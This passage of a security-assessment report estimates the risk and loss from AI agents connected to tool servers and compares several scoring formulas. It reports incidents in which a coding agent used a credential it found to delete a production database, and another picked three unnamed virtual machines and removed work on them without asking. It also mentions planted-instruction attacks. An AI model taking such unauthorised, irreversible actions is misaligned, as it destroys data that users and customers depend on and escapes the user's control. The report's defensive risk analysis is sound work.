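They agree on the main events. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched the machine and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent sent one request to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

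PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that Crane confirmed this. Halamish and Tokarev wrote a month later that some recent data was permanently lost, but they seem to be repeating the early reports.

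Two points remain in dispute:

- **Token permissions.** Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious.
- **Backups.** Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, citing its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site.

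Railway's better explanation of its backups doesn't help a customer who can't see or restore them, so an assessor in March would have been right to count the backups as lost.

Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how someone requested it. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while its API deleted them immediately. Someone who tested deletion only in the dashboard would have recorded it as reversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

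### What an assessment would have had to record

| Case | Fact that would have revealed the danger | How to find it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | An agent working in development could change production | Try to change a harmless production record from development |
| DataTalks.Club | One command could delete the database and its visible snapshots | Check the deletion settings, then delete a test database and look for its snapshots |
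| PocketOS | A token for domain names could delete any volume at once | Check the token's scope, then delete a test volume through the programming interface |

In the two cases from 2026, data class and a production tag would have shown that the databases mattered, but not how easily they could be lost. It would have been most useful to ask which copy would remain after the credential had deleted everything it could, and whether the company could restore that copy without help. Both agents ran commands directly instead of through a tool server, so the cases don't show how often tool servers cause such losses, but they are good evidence about credentials and backups.

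Adversa AI compared nine incidents and concluded that whether a loss was survivable or total depended on having backups kept off the machine. The three cases with full recovery (Replit, Kiro and the Supabase reset) all involved hosted systems, while the four with no recovery all involved files on someone's own computer. The pattern is plausible, but Adversa AI sells protection for agents and chose the cases itself.

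Some valuable data never appears in an inventory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on one of them might be lost. A backup of the shared code repository would not contain those changes, though a recent snapshot of the machine's disk might. An assessor should ask the users of virtual machines what they keep there and whether anyone backs up the disks.

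OpenAI rates the severity of model behaviour from 0 to 4, and deleting cloud data without approval is an example of level 3. The scale measures how far the model departed from what the user wanted. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database could get the same rating, so the rating can't replace an estimate of the loss.

### From these factors to a range

For destruction or an outage, a simple estimate is:

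```
loss = hours down × cost of an hour down
     + hours of data lost × cost of re-creating an hour's data
     + fixed costs, such as outside help
```

These are invented values for the production database:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours down, including the time to notice | 4 | 26 |
| Cost of an hour down | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Hours of data lost | 1 | 24 |
| Cost of re-creating an hour's data | $500 | $1,000 |
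| Fixed costs | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The loss is $13,500 with the low values ($8,000 + $500 + $5,000) and $174,000 with the high values. The same formula applies to quiet alteration if the company restores the last clean backup and loses everything entered since. For disclosure, the assessor can multiply the number of people by the cost of notifying and helping each one. The figures below assume 40,000 customers at $2 to $10 each, plus $50,000 to $200,000 for lawyers and investigators.

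| Event | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| `nightly-report` runs in a loop at $100 an hour for 1 to 60 hours | $100 | $6,000 |
| Attacker destroys the production database, backups survive | $14,000 | $174,000 |
| Attacker alters it, staff notice after five days | $74,000 | $294,000 |
| Attacker copies the customer database | $130,000 | $600,000 |
| Attacker destroys production and its backups, newest other copy is 90 days old | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |

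The last event can't happen with the two current roles, but one extra permission to delete backups would make it possible. That permission would raise the loss from destruction far more than any other input in the table. The ranges are wider than they need to be, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

For a service that earns no money, the assessor can report hours of downtime and hours of lost data instead. The DataTalks.Club case involved about 24 hours of downtime and no reported data loss.

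Both kinds of figure cover only the company's own losses. PocketOS's costs, for example, would not include the Saturday its customers spent rebuilding their bookings. The figures leave out the most harm when data leaks. A leaked ticket that gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner might cost the company a few hundred dollars but put the customer's life in danger. The assessor should therefore also record how many people a leak would affect and the worst that could plausibly happen to one of them.

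## Combining the factors into a risk estimate

A company with twenty tool servers has to decide which one to fix first and which repair would reduce risk the most. Several groups have published formulas that combine the relevant facts into one number. The formulas differ in what they score and in whether they account for the systems that the server's credential can access.

### AIVSS: a flaw's severity plus an uplift for the agent

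OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, publishes AIVSS, a system that scores a single flaw in a single AI agent from 0 to 10. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and this still appeared to be the latest release in early December.

The assessor starts with the flaw's severity on version 4.0 of CVSS. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics: autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The score follows from two formulas:

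```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default), and 0.50 if nobody knows of one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually talks an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1, which counts as high. OWASP concludes that in such cases the company should restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw. But the assistant scores high because of its memory, opacity and similar traits, even though it has no tools and can't reach anything.

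Version 0.5, from 2025, used an average instead:

```
AIVSS = (CVSS + sum of the ten factors) / 2 × threat multiplier
```

OWASP averaged the flaw's score and the agent's score because it considered the two equally important. But an average can hide a severe value behind a mild one. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in a simple agent with a factor sum of 4.0 would get 6.5, a medium score, even if the flaw gave an attacker full control of the machine. Version 0.8 fixes this by treating the CVSS score as a minimum that only the mitigation factor can lower.

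The new AIVSS formula pushes most scores towards the top of the scale instead. The CVSS scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical. OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equal, so a company with seven critical findings would not be able to use the scores to decide which to fix first.

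The choice of mitigation factor can outweigh all the other factors. Partial protection caps the score at 8.3, which rules out a critical rating, and strong protection caps it at 6.7, which also rules out a high one. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong protection provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work.

Some facts also count twice. Human approval lowers the autonomy factor, and the assessor may count it again as mitigation. Powerful tools raise the tools factor and can also raise the CVSS score, because CVSS 4.0 rates how badly a flaw affects other systems. OWASP wants assessors to consider every system that the compromised agent can reach when they choose this rating. The score therefore reflects the agent's reach, but only as none, low or high for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so one badly affected database can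 produce the same ratings as fifty.

OWASP's project team set the weights by judgement. As a check, it surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025 about which of its ten kinds of risk were most severe. They ranked goal manipulation among the top three, but the example of it above has the lowest score of the ten examples. The survey therefore gives the formula little support, though it doesn't refute it, because each example covers only one scenario. The survey also wasn't an independent check, because the respondents had helped to write the system.

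### MCP-in-SoS: weaknesses in the server's code

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scored the code of 222 popular MCP servers written in Python. Their programs found 15,962 possible weaknesses of 51 types, with at least one in 191 of the servers. For each type, the researchers took five values from two public catalogues, one of software weakness types and one of attack patterns, both kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

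```
likelihood = likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit
             × number of ways the weakness can enter software
impact     = typical severity × number of possible consequences
risk       = likelihood × impact
```

One type of weakness would apply to the invented company if `read_ticket` let a customer read someone else's ticket by changing the ticket number. MITRE lists no attack pattern for this weakness, so the researchers copied the values of a different pattern, in which an attacker reads files outside the permitted folder. The risk before rescaling is (3 × 3 × 1) × (5 × 3) = 135.

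The first two threes in this calculation stand for "high", while the last is the number of possible consequences. Multiplying ranks is questionable, because nobody has shown that a high likelihood is three times a low one. Suppose one weakness is high on one measure and low on another, while a second is medium on both. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the second weakness scores higher (4 against 3). With 1, 3 and 10, which represent the same ranking, the first scores higher (10 against 9). AIVSS has a similar problem, since it adds ranks for ten unrelated characteristics. OWASP warns against averaging finished scores for this reason, but its own formula produces those scores by doing arithmetic on ranks.

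Two of the inputs cause further problems. MITRE gives no likelihood of exploit for 76.4% of its weaknesses, and the researchers filled such gaps with the likelihood of attack, so in those cases the formula multiplies the same value by itself. The other input, the number of ways a weakness can enter software, may help predict how common the weakness is. But it is irrelevant once a scan has found the weakness in a particular server, because the other ways a programmer could have introduced it don't help an attacker.

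To score a whole server, Kumar and colleagues combine the risks of its findings:

```
server score = √(average of risk²) × log10(number of findings + 1)
```

Squaring gives severe weaknesses more weight than a plain average would, but not always enough to stop additional minor weaknesses from lowering the score. The most severe type, a wrong permission on a critical resource, has a rescaled risk of 100. A server with one such finding scores 30.1. If the scan also found 99 weaknesses with a risk of 5, the score would fall to 22.4.

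The paper places 65.9% of the 191 servers in its "high" and "very high" bands. These bands are relative, because the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100. Adding one extreme server to the sample could move many others into a different band.

Like the capability score of mcp-sec-audit, this method leaves out the server's cloud role. A server with a read-only role and one with an administrator's role get the same score if they run the same code. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the gap when they comment that the real effect of the confused deputy weakness, which scores only 5 out of 100, depends heavily on which tools and resources the server can reach. They don't compare the scores with actual attacks.

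### Trust and risk for a single action

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a test that a system would apply each time an agent wants to act. An agent's permissions usually stay the same while its trustworthiness changes, for example after it reads a stranger's text. The researchers call this a mismatch between trust and authorization. Their test compares the two, using values from 0 to 1:

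```
trust = source of the information × model's certainty × consistency
        × source of the tool × safety of what the tool returns
risk  = the largest of: confidentiality, irreversibility, scope
ratio = trust / risk
```

The system allows the action if the ratio is high enough, asks the user if it is somewhat lower, and blocks the action if it is very low. Scope means how far the effects can spread, and the paper suggests measuring it by the resources reachable in a permission graph. Whoever builds the system has to set the values and the thresholds.

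Taking the largest of the three risks prevents two harmless values from diluting a severe one. The drawback is that only the largest counts, so if the customer data already has a confidentiality value of 1, adding or removing access to the production database doesn't change the risk. The researchers deliberately leave likelihood out of the risk term because they want a firm limit on damage.

The paper's evidence is two case studies whose values the researchers chose. In one, a phone assistant taps the screen so fast that payment services freeze the user's accounts. In the other, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an assistant to transfer money.

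| Case | Trust | Risk | Ratio | Threshold | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tapping | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| Hidden transfer order | 0.027 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Trust can't exceed 1, so the last column is what a perfectly trusted agent would get. It is below the threshold in both cases, so the system would have stopped the same actions even if the user had carefully requested them. The cases therefore don't test whether the trust values help tell good actions from bad ones.

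The test could make the support agent safer, for example by blocking a reply that follows an instruction in a customer's ticket. It offers little protection if an attacker takes over the server, because the attacker can sign requests with the server's credential and skip any check that runs in the agent's software.

| Method | What it scores | Who sets the weights | Does reach enter? | Validation |
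|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS 0.8 | One flaw in one agent | OWASP's project team | Coarsely, through CVSS and the tools factor | Ten worked examples, a survey of contributors |
| MCP-in-SoS | The code of one server | MITRE's catalogues, with gaps filled by the researchers | No | None against real attacks |
| Trust and risk ratio | One action | Whoever builds the system | As one of three risks | Two case studies with chosen values |

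### An estimate in money

Expected loss is an older idea from insurance and engineering. For each kind of misuse, the assessor multiplies its yearly probability by the loss over everything it reaches, then adds up the results:

```
expected yearly loss = pM × L(RM) + pT × L(RT)
```

Here pM is the yearly probability of a misdirected agent, and pT is the yearly probability of a server takeover. RM and RT are the sets of resources that each can reach, found by traversing the access map. L is the loss if someone misuses everything in a set.

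The figures below are invented. The 10% estimate for misdirection is lower than the 22% estimate for leaks of any size because it covers only incidents that expose much of the ticket store. The losses are much larger than the direct costs of repair and notification because they include the loss of customers who leave.

| Kind of misuse | Yearly probability | What it reaches | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
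|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected agent | 0.10 | Ticket store ($200,000) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Server takeover | 0.02 | Ticket store, database copy ($2 million), production database ($5 million) | $7.2 million | $144,000 |
| Total | | | | $164,000 |

A takeover is five times less likely than misdirection but accounts for 88% of the expected loss. The company can now compare repairs by working out the total again after each one:

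| Repair | Misdirected agent | Server takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $144,000 | $164,000 |
| Halve the chance of misdirection | $10,000 | $144,000 | $154,000 |
| Block the route to the database copy | $20,000 | $104,000 | $124,000 |
| Remove the permission to change `nightly-report` | $20,000 | $44,000 | $64,000 |

Removing the permission saves $100,000 a year, ten times as much as halving the chance of misdirection. It also costs almost nothing, because none of the agent's tools uses that permission, whereas a better model or stricter approval of replies might cost far more. Blocking the route to the copy saves $40,000. An assessor who only counted the data stores within reach would rate that repair as highly as removing the permission.

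The assessor has to avoid counting the same loss twice here too. An incident in which a planted instruction leads to a takeover belongs only in the takeover row. The losses of several systems may also overlap. The company would hire one team of investigators after a takeover, not one for each system, and customers who would leave over either the leaked copy or the damaged production database can be lost only once. If such overlaps amount to $1 million, the takeover row falls by $20,000.

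The calculation also assumes that an attacker misuses everything within reach. If only half of attackers misused the production database, removing the permission would save $50,000, still far more than the $10,000 saved by halving misdirection.

### When the ranking of repairs changes

The company should check how wrong its figures would have to be before halving misdirection became the better repair. Removing the permission saves pT times the production loss, and halving misdirection saves half of pM times the ticket loss. If only one input changes, the ranking reverses at these points:

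| Input | Value used | Ranking reverses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a takeover | 2% | Below 0.2% |
| Loss from the production database | $5 million | Below $500,000 |
| Loss from the ticket store | $200,000 | Above $2 million |
| Yearly probability of misdirection | 10% | Never; at 100% the two repairs are equal |

The estimated loss from the production database needs the closest scrutiny. In the earlier estimate, the direct cost of an attacker altering the database was at most $294,000. With that figure and the same ticket loss, removing the permission would save about $5,900 a year, less than the $10,000 saved by halving misdirection. The ranking therefore depends on how many customers the company expects to lose after a serious incident. The company should remove the permission in any case because doing so is so cheap, but the expected loss of customers could affect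 where it spends its security budget.

Several inputs can be wrong at once. Suppose one repair appears to save ten times as much as another, and each of the four inputs has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ranking is wrong is about 4%. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten instead, the chance of a wrong ranking is about 20%. So even rough estimates can be good enough to choose between the two repairs.

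The probabilities aren't good enough to justify a figure like $164,000, which has three significant digits when they have only one. A manager who sees it may think somebody measured it. It would be more honest to report a range and say which repair is best across most of it.

### Rare, large losses

The expected loss of $164,000 a year is an average that no single year would match. If the two kinds of misuse are independent, the company has an 88% chance of experiencing neither in a given year and a 2% chance of a takeover that costs at least $7.2 million. Over ten years, the chance of at least one takeover is about 18%. Most companies could plan for a steady loss of $164,000 every year, but a $7.2 million loss might bankrupt a small company, even though the expected loss is the same.

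The assessor should therefore report the largest plausible loss and its probability alongside the average loss. Halving the chance of misdirection leaves both unchanged. Removing the permission cuts the largest loss to $2.2 million but leaves its probability at 2%. A company that could survive a loss of $3 million but not one of $7 million has a reason to remove the permission regardless of the average.

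A 2% yearly probability is also nearly impossible to check. Even if it were correct, the company would have a good chance of seeing no takeover for decades, so five years without one would be little evidence for or against it. The assessor can only check the factors behind it, such as how long known flaws stay unrepaired and who can connect to the server.

Danger to individual customers needs a separate entry in the risk estimate. If the assessor put a dollar value on it, the value of a large database would probably outweigh it in the total.

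### Scoring the same repair with AIVSS

Suppose the company's ticket server has a flaw rated 9.8, like the ones Trend Micro found in two unofficial cloud servers. CVSS version 3.1 gives this score to a flaw that anyone on the network can exploit, without logging in, to take full control of the affected system. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores in AIVSS. One of OWASP's examples, a flaw with the same characteristics and no effect on other systems, scores 9.3 under version 4.0.

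The support agent's factors might be 1 for control through ordinary language, 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other three. They add up to 4.0. With the default multiplier and no mitigation:

```
uplift = (10 − 9.3) × 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.27
AIVSS  = 9.3 + 0.27 = 9.57, rounded to 9.6
```

Removing the permission to change `nightly-report` doesn't affect the flaw or any of the ten factors, so the score stays at 9.6. An assessor who thinks the permission makes the tools more powerful could set the factor for the tools' power to 1 before the repair and 0.5 after it, but both scores would round to 9.6.

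OWASP's advice on reach doesn't help here. An attacker can copy customer data and overwrite the production database, so an assessor who includes the effects on other systems rates all three effects high, and CVSS 4.0 gives 10.0. After the repair, the attacker can still copy the customer database and overwrite every ticket, so all three effects and the score remain high. An uplift also can't raise a CVSS score of 10.0, so the ten factors no longer affect the result.

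| How the assessor scores the flaw | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.8, against OWASP's rules | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| CVSS 9.3, no effect on other systems | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| CVSS 10.0, high effect on other systems | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CVSS 9.3, with the repair counted as partial mitigation | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Expected yearly loss | $164,000 | $64,000 |

Only the mitigation factor can change the score, and any repair that the assessor called "partial" would change it by the same amount. Blocking the route to the database copy would also give 7.9, though it saves less than half as much. If the company already had partial protection before the repair, the score wouldn't change.

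AIVSS instead measures how urgently someone should deal with the flaw itself. A score of 9.6 is a good reason to patch the server quickly, but a poor basis for deciding which permissions to remove before the patch is ready or before anyone has found a flaw.

### When simple tiers are enough

A company with hundreds of servers can't estimate probabilities and losses for each one. It can sort them into a few tiers by rules that anyone can apply in minutes, for example:

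| Tier | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | A takeover could change production, or reach private data on more than 1,000 people | Full estimate of expected loss; a named manager accepts the remaining risk |
| Middle | A takeover could reach any other private data or live system | Review of permissions and tools every six months |
| Low | Only public or test data within reach | An inventory record and routine updates |

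The cut-offs are invented. The rules use only reach because the company can usually establish it from policies and maps, while the probability of misuse is much harder to know. Tiers also avoid most of the problems above because they involve no arithmetic on ranks, no average that could hide a severe fact, and no decimal places. Two assessors with the same map should assign the same tier, and if they don't, they can see which rule they disagree about.

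OWASP is also moving in this direction. Its guide recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores and judgement to sort agents into high, moderate and low risk. OWASP is also working with partners on a version of SSVC, an existing method that uses a decision tree to determine how soon to act on a flaw.

The main weakness of tiers is that they show progress poorly. The support server starts in the high tier because an attacker who took it over could change production. It stays there after the company removes the permission because an attacker could still copy the customer database. A team that watched only the tier would think it had achieved nothing. Tiers are therefore better for choosing which servers to study, and expected loss for choosing repairs within the high tier.

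### The factors a model should include

Each factor below changes one term of the expected-loss formula. Assigning it to a single term makes double counting easier to spot.

| Factor | Measure | Data source | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Operations that the tools in one session can carry out | Tool code, runs in a test account | RM |
| Effective permissions | Actions the role may take on each resource | All policies that apply to the role | RT |
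| Indirect reach | Further resources, with confirmed and doubtful routes | Access map, network rules, owners of secrets | RT |
| Text from outsiders | Planted instructions a year | Search of past tickets or messages | pM |
| Model's resistance | Share of planted instructions it follows | System card, the company's own tests | pM |
| Agent error | Harmful calls per 1,000 tasks | Replay of old tasks in a test account | pM |
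| Human approval | Share of harmful calls that reviewers miss | Harmless fakes placed among real calls | pM |
| Exposure of the server | Who can connect, and whether the server checks them | Network scan, server settings | pT |
| Flaws in the server | Severity, and days that known flaws stay open | Code review, flaw reports, version record | pT |
| Credential | Hours that a stolen copy keeps working, and from where | Credential settings, network policies | pT |
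| Origin of the software | Fixed version, reviewed updates | Inventory record | pT |
| Sensitivity of the data | Number of people concerned and worst harm to one of them | Data owner, samples of the data | L |
| Dependence on the system | Cost of an hour's outage | Service catalogue, connection logs | L |
| Recovery | Hours of data lost and hours to restore | Timed restore, permissions on backups | L |
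| Detection | Hours until someone stops the misuse | Staged test | L |

Narrowing a role permission can also reduce RM, but only if one of the tools uses that permission. CVSS belongs in the row on server flaws, where it helps judge what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not how likely an attack is.

Government agencies have published a broader list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Announcing it on 30 April, the NSA (2026) named five kinds of risk, most of which correspond to rows of the table:

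| Kind of risk in the guidance | Closest factors |
|---|---|
| Privilege: an agent with too many permissions makes one compromise worse | Effective permissions, indirect reach |
| Design and configuration: insecure set-up creates weaknesses | Exposure, flaws, credential |
| Behaviour: the agent pursues the wrong goal or deceives | Agent error, model's resistance |
| Structure: connected systems give attackers more ways in | Tools, indirect reach, origin of the software |
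| Accountability: opaque systems make actions hard to trace | Detection |

Accountability fits the formula least well. Poor records increase the loss by delaying detection, but they also prevent the company from establishing who was responsible, and the formula has no term for that. An assessor can record it separately, along with whether the logs would identify the employee behind a call.

The five kinds cover the causes of harm better than its size, with nothing specific on the value of the data or on backups. ASD (2026) partly fills this gap in its advice of 24 July by asking for ways to review an agent's actions, reverse them where necessary and stop the agent while it works. Reviewing actions depends on good logs, and reversing them depends on tested backups. Stopping the agent shortens any misuse if the stop also works when the agent runs outside the company's own tools.

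ASD's ACSC says on its website that the guidance also asks organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and assess how it might affect their operations. An expected-loss estimate does this more directly than a severity score because it starts from particular events and the systems they would reach. *Careful adoption* also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. The invented company, for example, might run `nightly-report` on a fixed schedule and take `run_report` away from the agent. If the company also removed the server's permissions to run and change the function, an attacker who took over the server would have no route to the production database.
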